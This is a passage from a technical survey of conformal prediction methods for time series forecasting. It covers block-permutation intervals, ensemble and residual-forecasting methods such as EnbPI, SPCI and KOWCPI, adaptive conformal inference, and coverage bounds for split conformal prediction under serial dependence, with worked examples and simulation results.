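6. Keep $y$ if $\hat p(y)>\alpha$, and repeat for every candidate on a grid.

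A second version, with overlapping blocks, uses all $T$ cyclic shifts instead of every $b$-th one.

If the fitting method ignores the order of the observations, a shift leaves the fitted model unchanged, so the forecaster can fit once per candidate and permute only the residuals. Otherwise, each arrangement needs its own fit for each candidate, and 100 candidates with 200 arrangements require 20,000 fits. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), researchers generally consider the original procedure infeasible for high-dimensional data. To reduce the computation, a referee of the 2018 paper suggested fitting the model once on a training set and shifting only the calibration set. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini developed this version for daily supply and demand curves in the Italian gas market in *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate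 Functional Time Series* (2021).

### Eight residuals in blocks of two

Suppose we have six observed periods and a candidate path for the next two, and the model fit to all eight leaves absolute residuals of 0.5, 1.2, 0.2, 0.4, 1.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.1. The score is the sum of the last two residuals, and blocks of two allow four arrangements.

| Shift | Order of the periods | Last two residuals | Score |
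|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 0.8, 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3 4 5 6 7 8 1 2 | 0.5, 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 5 6 7 8 1 2 3 4 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 7 8 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 1.6, 0.9 | 2.5 |

Two of the four scores are at least 1.9, so the p-value is 0.5. The overlapping version adds the four odd shifts, with scores of 1.6, 1.4, 2.0 and 1.7, so its p-value is 3/8. One of these extra scores pairs period 8 with period 1, which are neighbours only because the series wraps around.

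With four arrangements, the p-value can only be 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, so a 90 per cent set would contain every possible path. The highest level at which the set can exclude any path is 75 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with all eight shifts. In general, $\alpha$ must be at least $1/K$ for the set to exclude any path, so a 90 per cent set needs at least 20 periods with blocks of two, including the two in the future, and at least 60 with blocks of six.

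A full shuffle of the eight residuals would pair each one with every other. Of the 28 possible pairs, 11 have a sum of at least 1.9, which gives a p-value of 0.39, close to 3/8. But a full shuffle can be systematically wrong when errors are serially correlated. Suppose the errors follow an AR(1) with $\rho=0.8$ and variance one, and the forecaster uses $|e_7+e_8|$ as the score for an interval for the two-period total. The sum of two neighbouring errors has standard deviation 1.90, compared with only 1.41 for two errors from distant periods. In a long series almost all shuffled pairs are distant, so the nominal 90 per cent interval would cover only about 78 per cent of totals. Block shifts avoid this error because they keep neighbouring pairs intact.

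A forecast one period ahead has no pairs to keep together. If the fit does not depend on the order of the observations, the $T$ cyclic shifts bring each residual to the last position exactly once, and the result is the ordinary full conformal interval. With blocks of length $b > 1$, only every $b$-th residual reaches the last position. Diquigiovanni and colleagues point out that the split version then amounts to ordinary conformal prediction on every $b$-th score.

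### When coverage is exact

Coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ at every sample size if the allowed shifts leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged. The proof requires the shifts to form a group, meaning that one shift followed by another is also an allowed shift, and that every shift can be undone by another. Every shifted version of the data therefore produces the same $K$ scores and the same cutoff, their $\lceil K(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest value. At most $\alpha K$ of the scores exceed this cutoff. Since all $K$ arrangements have the same distribution, their scores are equally likely to exceed it, so the score for the original order does so with probability at most $\alpha$.

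Exchangeable data satisfy the condition, so the usual finite-sample guarantee still holds with blocks. A weaker requirement is invariance under cyclic shifts alone, which *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) calls cyclic exchangeability. The alternating series of zeros and ones with a random start meets it whenever $T$ is even. An AR(1) with $\rho\neq0$ does not, because a shift puts the last value next to the first, and in a long series those two are almost independent.

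The proof also works for fitting methods that depend on the order of the data, as long as the forecaster refits the model to each rearranged series. The method that fits a curve through every point except the last had zero coverage in ordinary full conformal prediction, which fits once per candidate. If the forecaster refits it after every shift, it misses a different point each time, so the scores become comparable and coverage is again at least $1-\alpha$ when the data are exchangeable.

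### The bound for dependent series

For a stationary series that is not cyclically exchangeable, the theorem compares $S$ with an ideal score $S_*$, which uses fixed, unknown quantities in place of estimates. In a regression, $S_*$ might be computed from the true errors. Let $F(x)=P(S_*(Z)<x)$, and let $\tilde F(x)$ be the share of arrangements whose ideal score is below $x$. The theorem states that

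$$\big|P(\text{the set contains the outcome})-(1-\alpha)\big|\ \le\ 6\delta_1+4\delta_2+2D\big(\delta_2+2\sqrt{\delta_2}\big)+\gamma_1+\gamma_2.$$

- $\delta_1$ measures how far the permutation distribution is from ergodic behaviour. With probability at least $1-\gamma_1$, $\tilde F$ and $F$ differ by at most $\delta_1$ at every $x$.
- $\delta_2$ measures estimation error. With probability at least $1-\gamma_2$, the root mean squared difference between $S$ and $S_*$ over all arrangements is at most $\delta_2$, and so is the difference for the original order.
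- $D$ is an upper bound on the density of the ideal score. The more tightly the scores crowd together, the more ranks a small estimation error can change.

The coefficients come from tracking how far the rank of the actual score can be from its ideal counterpart $F(S_*(Z))$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Call an arrangement bad if its estimated score is off by $\sqrt{\delta_2}$ or more. Since the mean squared error is at most $\delta_2^2$, the share of bad arrangements is at most $\delta_2$. The others can cross a given threshold only if their ideal score lies within $\sqrt{\delta_2}$ of it, and the share for which this happens is at most $2D\sqrt{\delta_2}+2\delta_1$. Adding the remaining errors, Chernozhukov and colleagues find that the rank is off by at most

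$$r=3\delta_1+2\delta_2+D\big(\delta_2+2\sqrt{\delta_2}\big).$$

An error of this size matters only if the ideal rank falls within $r$ of the cutoff $1-\alpha$, and this happens with probability at most $2r$. The two $\gamma$ terms account for the probability that one of the conditions fails.

To make $\delta_1$ and $\gamma_1$ vanish, the 2018 authors assume strong mixing. The strong mixing coefficient $a(k)$ is the largest possible difference between $P(A\cap B)$ and $P(A)P(B)$ when $A$ depends on the series up to some period and $B$ on the series at least $k$ periods later. It is at most half the β-mixing coefficient at the same separation. If the ideal scores of the non-overlapping blocks, put in time order, are stationary and their coefficients $a(1),a(2),\dots$ sum to at most $M$, then

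$$E\Big[\sup_x|\tilde F(x)-F(x)|^2\Big]\ \le\ \frac{1+4M}{K}\Big(3+\frac{\log K}{2\log2}\Big)^2.$$

Dividing the right-hand side by $\delta_1^2$ gives a valid $\gamma_1$. The printed lemma divides by $\delta_1$, but its proof yields $\delta_1^2$. With $\delta_1=K^{-1/4}$, for example, both terms tend to zero as the number of blocks grows. For overlapping blocks, the join between the end and the start of the series splits the scores into two stationary stretches and one block that straddles the join, and the terms still tend to zero. Stationary autoregressions satisfy the mixing condition if their shocks are i.i.d. with a density.

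The estimation terms vanish if the fitted scores converge to the ideal ones. In an AR(1), the residual is off by $|\hat\rho-\rho|\,|Y_{t-1}|$, which is typically about $\sigma/\sqrt T$. For other models, the 2018 paper cites standard consistency results for the lasso (a regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero), linear autoregressions and neural networks.

These results establish convergence, but the bound is far too loose to use as a numerical guarantee. For an AR(1) with standard normal shocks, $D$ is about 0.8. With 200 periods, $\delta_2$ is about 0.07, and the term $4D\sqrt{\delta_2}$ alone is about 0.85. Bringing this term below one percentage point would take roughly ten billion periods. The lemma is also loose. For 1,000 independent scores, it bounds the root mean squared distance between $\tilde F$ and $F$ by 0.25, but the distance is about 0.03 on average. Diquigiovanni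 and colleagues prove a bound for the split version with coefficients of 3 on $\delta_1$, 1 on $\delta_2$ and 1 on the term with $D$. This halves the dominant term, but the bound is still far too loose.

In simulations, coverage is much better than the bound suggests. The simulated regressions had 100 predictors, of which five mattered, and AR(1) errors with coefficient $\rho$. The lasso was fitted to 100 or 200 periods. Over 2,000 simulated series per setting, coverage of the nominal 90 per cent intervals stayed very close to 90 per cent for a wide range of $\rho$, with some undercoverage only when $\rho$ was very high. But the forecasts were one period ahead with $b=1$, so these were ordinary full conformal intervals, and the experiment supports the theorem without testing longer blocks.

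### Are blocks necessary?

Longer blocks leave fewer permutations, so the cutoff is noisier and fewer levels are attainable. But the scores also come from periods further apart, so they depend less on each other.

In 2025 Qu and colleagues concluded that asymptotic validity does not require blocking, because their limit theorem holds for full conformal intervals, which rank individual residuals. They added that blocks might still improve finite-sample performance by reducing the serial dependence between scores.

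The first part of this was not new, because the 2018 theorem already allows $b=1$ for one-step forecasts, and Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Distributional conformal prediction*, dropped blocks. They estimate the whole conditional distribution of the outcome, find the outcome's rank within it, and use the rank's distance from one half as the score. Coverage tends to $1-\alpha$ if the estimated ranks approach those given by some fixed function and the empirical distribution of the resulting scores converges to a sufficiently smooth limit. The fixed function need not be the true conditional distribution, so the result also holds for misspecified models.

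For small samples, a variance argument counts against longer blocks in one-step forecasting. Suppose the scores are stationary and $T=Kb$. The share of all $T$ scores below a threshold $x$ is the average of $b$ thinned shares, each computed from every $b$-th score with a different starting position. These shares have the same mean and variance, so their average has no larger variance. Using all the scores therefore estimates $F(x)$ at least as precisely as using every $b$-th one. Thinning can still help because the scores it keeps are further from the forecast period, so the cutoff may depend less on the outcome to be covered.

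Existing experiments show no net gain from longer blocks. Diquigiovanni and colleagues simulated series of curves with 25 to 1,000 periods, using blocks of 1, 3 and 6 and a target coverage of 75 per cent. Coverage was between 72.9 and 76.5 per cent in all 139 combinations of design, block length and forecasting model. Longer blocks made the size of the bands more variable and, with 50 or 100 periods, increased their median size. *Conformal Prediction Bands for Two-Dimensional Functional Time Series* (Ajroldi, Diquigiovanni and colleagues, 2022) reports much the same result for simulated surfaces with 119 periods. With its 59 calibration scores and blocks of six, only nine past scores remain, so a 90 per cent band has to use the largest.

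Both teams chose the calibration periods at random, so neighbouring calibration scores were already about two periods apart on average. Diquigiovanni and colleagues also simulated only weakly dependent processes, and they suggest that blocks may be worth considering when dependence is stronger.

Longer blocks can help with seasonal series, even when predicting only one step ahead. Suppose a rule's errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations that alternate between 1 and 3, and a coin toss decides which comes first. With $b=1$, the half-width of the 90 per cent interval converges to about 3.8, which covers nearly every outcome in quiet periods but only 80 per cent in noisy ones. With $b=2$, the method compares the next period only with past periods of the same type. The half-width converges to 1.64 in quiet periods and 4.93 in noisy ones, and coverage is 90 per cent in both.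 The ergodicity condition fails here because $\tilde F$ converges to the distribution for one type of period rather than to $F$, but the condition is only sufficient, not necessary.

Blocks are also useful for checking afterwards whether a run of intervals has covered often enough. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) uses blocks of the observed series to estimate how much measured coverage varies by chance. In simulations with strong memory, a nominal 5 per cent test of correct coverage rejected 13.85 per cent of the time in the shortest series and 5.65 per cent in the longest, which had about a million periods. The moving-block bootstrap, which joins randomly chosen blocks into artificial series, rejected 44 per cent of the time in the longest series with the same block length.

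## Intervals built from ensemble residuals and re-estimated quantiles (2021 to 2025)

Refitting a model for every candidate outcome is impractical for random forests and neural networks. In *Conformal prediction for time series*, Xu and Xie (2020) proposed ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI), a method that trains a few dozen models once and then uses them without refitting them. A conference version appeared in 2021 and an extended journal version in 2023. Xu and Xie's later methods use the same residuals but forecast how large the next one will be.

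### How EnbPI works

Suppose the forecaster has observed $T$ periods.

1. Draw $B$ bootstrap samples, each made of $T$ periods picked at random with replacement, and fit a model to each.
2. For each period $i$, average the forecasts of the models whose samples missed that period. Subtract this average from $Y_i$ to get a leave-one-out residual, and keep its sign.
3. Average the leave-one-out forecasts for period $T+1$ to get the central forecast.
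4. Find the $\beta$ between 0 and $\alpha$ for which the $\beta$ and $1-\alpha+\beta$ quantiles of the residuals are closest together, and add these two quantiles to the central forecast.
5. After every $s$ periods, add the $s$ new residuals to the pool and drop the $s$ oldest. Do not refit the models.

A bootstrap sample misses a given period with probability $(1-1/T)^T$, or about 37 per cent. With 25 models, about nine are therefore trained without that period and can be used for its leave-one-out forecast. This requires 25 fits instead of the $T$ fits of the jackknife. Step 4 makes the interval asymmetric when the errors are skewed, as they are for solar power.

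The sliding pool in step 5 is meant for series that drift. On a stationary series, it keeps the quantile estimates from becoming more precise as data accumulate, because it never holds more than $T$ residuals.

### The coverage bound

The theory assumes that $Y_t=f(X_t)+\varepsilon_t$ for some unknown function $f$. The errors $\varepsilon_t$ are stationary and strongly mixing, with mixing coefficients that sum to less than $M$, and their distribution function has slope at most $L$. The models also have to estimate $f$ well. The root mean squared difference between the leave-one-out forecasts and $f$ is at most $\delta_T$, and so is the difference at the new point. Then

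$$\big|P(Y_{T+1}\in C\mid X_{T+1}=x)-(1-\alpha)\big|\ \le\ 12\,s_T+4(L+1)\big(\delta_T^{2/3}+\delta_T\big),$$

$$s_T=\Big[\frac{1+4M}{T}\Big(3+\frac{\log T}{2\log 2}\Big)^2\Big]^{1/3}.$$

The first term bounds how far the distribution of $T$ true errors can be from the long-run distribution. It is the only term that depends on $M$, and so the only one affected by dependence between errors. For independent errors, Xu and Xie replace $s_T$ with the smaller $\sqrt{\log(16T)/T}$. The formula for $s_T$ above comes from their proof. The simplified version in their statement of the result, $(M/2)^{1/3}(\log T)^{2/3}/T^{1/3}$, is too small by a factor of at least 1.6 in large samples.

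The second term is estimation error. Xu and Xie bound it as in the 2018 block-permutation proof, but they count a residual as bad if it is off by at least $\delta_T^{2/3}$ rather than the earlier proof's $\sqrt{\delta_2}$, which gives a faster rate.

The bound establishes convergence but gives no useful numerical guarantee at ordinary sample sizes. With 1,000 periods, the first term exceeds 4 even if $M$ is zero, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about half a billion periods.

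The proof of the conditional claim also needs an assumption missing from the list above, that $\varepsilon_{T+1}$ has the same distribution whatever the value of $X_{T+1}$. This assumption fails if the errors are serially correlated and the predictors include past outcomes. For example, the zero forecast for the Gaussian AR(1) with $\rho=0.8$, where $X_t=Y_{t-1}$ and $f=0$, meets every condition on the list with $\delta_T=0$, but its intervals cover only 53 per cent of outcomes after a value of 2, as calculated earlier.

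Consistent estimation of $f$ is also a strong requirement, and marginal coverage does not require it, because a fixed prediction rule on a stationary, ergodic series reaches the target coverage even when it is very inaccurate. If the estimator is consistent and the errors are also independent of the predictors, however, the EnbPI interval converges to the shortest interval with correct coverage at each predictor value.

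### Solar radiation in Atlanta

Xu and Xie's main experiment used hourly solar radiation in Atlanta in 2018, excluding night hours, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. They trained on the first part of the year and tested on the rest. When they trained on the first tenth, EnbPI covered 89 per cent of outcomes. Adaptive conformal inference, which changes its target level after every hit or miss, covered 83 per cent. The jackknife+-after-bootstrap, which uses similar ensembles but no sliding pool, covered 75 per cent, and split conformal prediction covered 65 per cent. When they trained on the first 28 per cent, EnbPI and the adaptive method both covered about 91 per cent, and the adaptive intervals were narrower, with a width of 212 against 227 for EnbPI.

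This mostly tested how the methods handle drift, because the first tenth of the year is winter and methods that never update their residuals were using January errors to predict July. The comparison also favoured EnbPI, whose figures come from whichever of four forecasting models gave the narrowest intervals with valid coverage. In a harder test, with five-hour-ahead forecasts and a quarter of the data missing, average coverage at each hour was near 90 per cent, but coverage fell well below that in the summer.

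### Forecasting the next residual

EnbPI gives every residual in its pool the same weight. If the last three forecasts were all much too low, the next one probably will be too, but the EnbPI interval barely moves. In *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series*, Xu and Xie (2023) found strong serial correlation in the residuals of a random forest fitted to the Atlanta data, and proposed SPCI, a method that uses this correlation. When errors are correlated, conditioning on recent ones can also make intervals narrower. For the zero forecast of the AR(1) above, the ideal half-width falls from 1.645 to 0.99.

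SPCI starts from the same leave-one-out residuals as EnbPI. It divides them into overlapping windows of $w+1$ residuals and fits a quantile random forest that predicts the distribution of the last residual in each window from the first $w$. The forest then estimates quantiles of the next residual from the latest $w$, and SPCI picks $\beta$ as in EnbPI. Only the forest is refitted every period.

The forest weights past residuals. Each tree sorts the stretches into leaves, which are groups with similar predictors. Suppose there are two trees, and the latest residuals fall into a leaf with four past stretches in the first tree and a leaf with two in the second. A stretch in both leaves gets the average of $1/4$ and $1/2$, or 0.375. A stretch in only the first leaf gets 0.125, and one in only the second gets 0.25. The estimated quantiles are quantiles of the past outcomes under these weights.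 Barber and colleagues had proposed weighted quantiles for drifting data in 2022, but with weights fixed in advance.

The theorem for SPCI does not need a correct forecasting model. It concerns the rank $U_t$ of each residual within its true conditional distribution given the previous $w$ residuals. If those $w$ residuals carry all the relevant information from the past, the ranks are independent. Otherwise, the covariance between the events that two ranks fall below given thresholds must depend only on the distance $k$ between the ranks and must decay as $k$ grows, though the decay can be as slow as $1/\log(k+1)$. Xu and Xie conclude that conditional coverage converges in probability to $1-\alpha$ when the conditional distribution is also smooth and the forest weights are of order $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of stretches.

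The condition on the weights conflicts with another step of the proof. For the estimate to be consistent, the forest has to put nearly all its weight on stretches that closely resemble the latest one. But if no weight exceeds $c/n$, the stretches within a distance $r$ of the latest one, which make up a share $p(r)$ of all stretches, have a combined weight of at most about $c\,p(r)$. For continuous residuals this bound tends to zero as $r$ shrinks, so most of the weight stays on stretches some distance away. The variance step, which uses the condition, would also work if the largest weight merely tended to zero and the covariances were summable, although summability rules out the slowest rates of covariance decay.

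The result is also stated as coverage given the predictors $X_t$, but the argument conditions on the last $w$ residuals. The two differ unless $X_t$ adds no information about the next error beyond those residuals. The result is therefore better read as coverage for periods that follow similar recent errors. With enough data, the interval should have the right coverage after a run of large errors as well as after a run of small ones.

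The 2023 experiments used a coverage target of 90 per cent and the last fifth of each series as the test set. On wind speeds at US wind farms, SPCI covered 95 per cent with an average width of 2.65, compared with 93 per cent and 6.38 for EnbPI. On Australian electricity data, SPCI covered 93 per cent with an average width of 0.22, compared with 91 per cent and 0.32 for EnbPI. On solar radiation, the widths were similar (47.6 for SPCI and 49.0 for EnbPI), with coverage of 91 and 88 per cent. The wind series lasted one week at 15-minute intervals, so its test set had only about 134 periods. The difference in coverage on that series could easily be noise, although the difference in width is far too large to be.

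SPCI did less well after abrupt changes. In a simulation with change points, its coverage was 87 per cent, below the 90 per cent target. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.075 raised coverage to 90 per cent, but the intervals were then slightly wider than those of the fixed-weight method of Barber and colleagues (4.18 against 4.13).

### Kernel weights

Lee, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction*, replaced the forest with a kernel estimator, a classical way of weighting past cases by their distance from the present one. Their method is called KOWCPI. Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th stretch of $w$ past residuals, $e_i$ the residual that followed it, and $x$ the latest stretch. The estimated distribution of the next residual is

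$$\hat F(b\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \hat W_i\,\mathbf 1\{e_i\le b\},\qquad \hat W_i=\frac{p_i\,K_h(x_i-x)}{\sum_j p_j\,K_h(x_j-x)}.$$

The kernel $K_h$ is largest at zero and vanishes beyond a distance set by the bandwidth $h$. The adjustments $p_i$ correct for lopsided neighbourhoods. After an unusually large error, most of the similar past stretches contain smaller errors than the latest one, which would pull the estimate towards normal conditions. The method therefore chooses the $p_i$ that maximise $\sum_i\log p_i$, which keeps them as equal as possible, subject to $\sum_i p_i=1$ and

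$$\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,(x_i-x)\,K_h(x_i-x)=0.$$

Under this constraint the weighted average of the neighbours equals $x$. In practice the algorithm solves a one-dimensional problem that balances only the most recent residual in each stretch.

The coverage theorem assumes stationary residuals whose strong mixing coefficients fall at least as fast as $\tau^{-(2+d)}$ for some $d>0$. The original series need not be stationary, provided that the forecasting model, which is trained beforehand, removes the nonstationary part. With smooth densities and a suitable bandwidth, coverage given the recent residuals converges in probability to $1-\alpha$. The gap is of order

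$$h^2+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n h^w}}$$

plus twice the largest weight.

With the bandwidth that balances the two terms, the error is of order $n^{-2/(w+4)}$, so it shrinks more slowly when the window is longer. For $n=1{,}000$ and ignoring constants, it is about 0.06 with one past residual and 0.37 with ten. Longer windows also need faster mixing. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that the best bandwidth meets their conditions when $d>w/2$, rather than $d>1/2$ as they state, and the two agree only for $w=1$. So the guarantee is most useful to a forecaster with a long history of errors and reason to think that the last one or two contain most of the information.

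There is also a finite-sample bound on marginal coverage, which compares the estimated weights with ideal ones. The ideal weights depend on the joint density of the residuals under all $(n+1)!$ orderings, so a forecaster cannot compute the bound.

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues used the wind and electricity data sets from the SPCI paper and a different solar series, again with a 90 per cent target. Every method used a random forest of ten trees for its forecasts. The table gives coverage and average width.

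| Method | Electricity | Wind speed | Solar radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOWCPI | 90%, 0.22 | 91%, 2.41 | 90%, 48.8 |
| SPCI | 90%, 0.29 | 94%, 2.61 | 92%, 84.2 |
| EnbPI | 93%, 0.36 | 92%, 5.25 | 87%, 106.0 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 89%, 0.32 | 88%, 8.26 | 89%, 143.9 |
| Split conformal | 87%, 0.30 | 86%, 8.20 | 89%, 142.0 |

Most of the gain comes from conditioning on recent residuals, whichever method is used. On wind speeds, SPCI and KOWCPI intervals are less than a third as wide as split conformal ones and cover more often. It is less clear which of the two is better. On electricity, SPCI's average width in 2023, with forecasts from an ensemble of 25 bootstrap models, was 0.22, the same as KOWCPI's here. KOWCPI also depends heavily on its adjustments, and without them its coverage on the solar data fell to 41 per cent. Because it narrows its intervals quickly when errors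 shrink, its coverage sometimes drops briefly when conditions change.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped stationarity altogether. Their method computes each interval at a working level $\alpha_t$ and then updates it,

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it covered, and $\gamma>0$ is a step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, so the next interval is wider, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Adding up the updates over $N$ periods gives

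$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N m_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{N+1}}{\gamma N}.$$

The level stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$ because the method returns the whole real line, which never misses, when the level is at or below zero, and the empty set, which always misses, when it is at or above one. The right-hand side therefore goes to zero as $N$ grows, for any sequence of outcomes. If $\alpha_1=0.1$, the share of misses is within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 periods and within 1.8 points after 10,000.

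This is a long-run frequency, not a probability at each date, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it a weaker guarantee. A forecaster could meet a 90% target by giving the whole real line on nine days out of every ten and the empty set on the tenth. The guarantee is useful to someone who issues thousands of forecasts and cares about the total number of misses, such as an electricity grid operator, but it offers little for a single decision about next quarter. A larger step size tightens the bound and speeds up the response to drift but makes the interval widths less stable.

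### A comparison from 2025

In the simulations of *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, Stocker and colleagues used the same kind of model for every method, an autoregression estimated once by least squares. They generated 50 series per setting, each with 900 periods split equally between training, calibration and testing. Three of the four processes were stationary: an AR(1) with coefficient 0.8, a process with slightly longer memory, and one whose variance depended on its last value.

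On these three, split conformal prediction, weighted versions of it, adaptive conformal inference and EnbPI all had coverage close to the 90 per cent target. EnbPI had the widest intervals. Stocker and colleagues conclude that plain split conformal prediction is enough for stable, weakly dependent series. Their block version of it fell visibly short of the target with blocks of two and three, which is surprising because Diquigiovanni and colleagues had found near-target coverage. Stocker and colleagues suggest that the block size may need more careful tuning.

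In the fourth process, the mean jumped by one standard deviation of the noise at the start of the test period. Split conformal coverage fell to about 84 per cent, while adaptive conformal inference, EnbPI and two schemes that put more weight on recent calibration scores stayed near 90 per cent. The two schemes' coverage is hard to explain, because their weights, as described, applied only to scores from before the jump, which contain no information about it. A third scheme, which used only the last 50 calibration scores, covered 81 per cent.

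The stationary results are a weaker test than they seem. An autoregression fits the AR(1) process almost perfectly, so its residuals are nearly independent and leave little for the more elaborate methods to exploit. Stocker and colleagues measured average coverage, average width and running time, which would not reveal poor conditional coverage on the process with changing variance. The simulations also omitted SPCI and KOWCPI, which are designed to improve conditional coverage.

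## How much coverage split conformal loses under dependence (2022 to 2026)

Plain split conformal prediction ignores the order of its calibration scores, yet its coverage on time series is often close to the target. In *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022) simulated an AR(1) and used gradient boosting to forecast each value from the previous 11. For each autoregressive coefficient, they ran 10,000 simulations, each time training on 1,000 periods, calibrating on 500 and forecasting the next one. The nominal 90 per cent intervals covered more than 89 per cent of outcomes for every coefficient up to 0.99. Coverage fell to 81 per cent at 0.999 and 77 per cent at 0.9999.

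The rank argument and the loose bounds for block permutations and ensembles cannot explain this. Since 2022, several papers have bounded split conformal's coverage loss under dependence for any forecasting model, even an inaccurate one.

### Swapping two observations

The simplest of these bounds comes from the 2022 paper by Barber and colleagues on non-exchangeable data. Let $S=(S_1,\dots,S_{n+1})$ be the scores of a fixed rule, with the new score last, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the same list with $S_i$ and $S_{n+1}$ swapped. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For ordinary split conformal prediction,

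$$P(\text{coverage})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\frac1{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^n d_{TV}\big(S,S^{(i)}\big).$$

The proof starts from the fact that the interval covers when $S_{n+1}$ is at most the $k$-th smallest of all $n+1$ scores, with $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$. Swapping $S_i$ and $S_{n+1}$ leaves the $k$-th smallest score unchanged, so the same event for the swapped list $S^{(i)}$ is that $S_i$ is at most the $k$-th smallest score. The probabilities of the two events therefore differ by at most $d_{TV}(S,S^{(i)})$. At least $k$ of the $n+1$ scores are no larger than the $k$-th smallest, so averaging over $i$ gives the bound.

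This bound works well for slow drift, where a swap is hard to detect. In a dependent series, a swap can be easy to detect because it puts a value among unrelated neighbours. In a Gaussian AR(1) with variance one and $\rho=0.8$, for example, the difference $Y_i-\rho Y_{i-1}$ has variance $1-\rho^2=0.36$. After the swap, the value in position $i$ comes from the end of the series, and for most $i$ the variance of the difference is close to $1+\rho^2=1.64$. The total variation distance between normal distributions with these variances is 0.35. Barber and colleagues also allow the bound to be computed from the data instead of the scores, but it can then guarantee no more than about 55 per cent coverage for a 90 per cent interval, however long the series is.

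The bound can be much tighter when it uses scores instead of data. Barber and colleagues consider a regression on $p$ serially correlated normal predictors, with independent normal errors. For full conformal prediction with least squares, they show that the distance between the original and swapped residuals is at most $\sqrt8\,\kappa\,p/\sqrt{n+1-p}$, where $\kappa$ measures how close the predictors' covariance matrix is to being singular. If $\kappa$ stays bounded, this distance tends to zero as $n$ grows, although the distance between the original and swapped data does not. But if the scores are serially correlated, the swap also separates neighbouring scores, and the bound again stays away from zero however large $n$ is.

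### Concentration and decoupling

Oliveira and colleagues returned to the older idea of estimating the distribution of scores from a long stretch of them, instead of comparing reordered series. They studied how accurate this estimate is at a given sample size. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of the 2022 paper, states two conditions, both concerning a threshold $q$ that may depend on the training data but not on the calibration data.

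- *Concentration.* With probability at least $1-\delta_{cal}$, the share of calibration scores at or below $q$ is within $\varepsilon_{cal}$ of the probability that a fresh, independent score is at or below $q$.
- *Decoupling.* The probability that the new score is at or below $q$ is within $\varepsilon_{train}$ of the same probability for a fresh score.

Under these conditions coverage is at least

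$$1-\alpha-\varepsilon_{cal}-\delta_{cal}-\varepsilon_{train}.$$

To see why, let $q$ be the $1-\alpha-\varepsilon_{cal}$ quantile of a fresh score, given the training data. Concentration implies that the calibration quantile is at least $q$ except with probability $\delta_{cal}$. Decoupling implies that the new score is at most $q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha-\varepsilon_{cal}-\varepsilon_{train}$. The argument does not require the model to be accurate.

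For stationary β-mixing series, Oliveira and colleagues verify concentration by a blocking argument. They cut $n$ calibration scores into $2m$ blocks of length $a$ and look at every other block. These blocks are at least $a$ steps apart, so treating them as independent costs at most $4(m-1)\beta(a)$ in probability. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent variables, then applies to the block averages. For a rule fixed in advance and $n=2ma$, this gives

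$$\varepsilon_{cal}=\tilde\sigma(a)\sqrt{\frac{4\ell}{n}}+\frac{\ell}{3m},\qquad \ell=\log\frac{4}{\delta_{cal}-4(m-1)\beta(a)},$$

$$\tilde\sigma(a)^2=\frac14+\frac2a\sum_{j=1}^{a-1}(a-j)\,\beta(j).$$

Training the rule on the preceding data adds another term, because the analysis has to skip the first few calibration scores. The blocks are used only in the proof, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose their length.

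If the mixing coefficients fall fast enough, the coverage penalty is of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. Oliveira and colleagues point out that the corresponding bound for i.i.d. data has the same order. That i.i.d. bound comes from a concentration argument, which allows a loss of about 6 percentage points with 1,000 scores, even though the rank argument shows that i.i.d. scores lose no coverage. Much of the penalty therefore comes from the method of proof rather than from dependence.

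### Markov chains

In a Markov chain, the future depends on the past only through the current state. Zheng and Proutiere (2024), in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, use concentration inequalities made for such chains. Their bound depends on the mixing time $t_{mix}$, the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within 1/4 of its long-run distribution in total variation, whatever the starting state. For a fixed rule and a chain that starts in its long-run distribution, the loss is at most

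$$u+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2n u^2}{9\,t_{mix}}\Big)$$

for every $u>0$. The best $u$ gives a loss of order $\sqrt{t_{mix}\log n/n}$. They also allow the chain to start elsewhere, at the price of terms that measure how quickly it settles down.

Because the mixing time must hold whatever the starting state, the bound is vacuous for a Gaussian AR(1). This process can start arbitrarily far from zero and then take arbitrarily long to return, so its mixing time is infinite. The mixing time is finite for aperiodic chains with finitely many states that can all reach one another.

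Zheng and Proutiere also propose thinning, which keeps every $K$-th calibration score. If $\beta(\tau)$ is at most a constant times $\rho^\tau$, the best $K$ is of order $\log n/\log(1/\rho)$, and their bound on lost coverage falls to order $1/(n\log n\,\log(1/\rho))$. This second result does cover the AR(1). Thinning leaves a much smaller calibration set. One of their simulations uses a random walk that moves around a circle of 20 states and stays put half the time, for which $\rho$ is about 0.976. With 1,000 calibration scores, their formula gives $K\approx195$ and leaves five scores, too few for a finite 90 per cent interval. In the simulations, thinned intervals covered more often than ordinary ones, and more often than the target when $n$ was small. The coverage of ordinary intervals also approached the target as $n$ grew.

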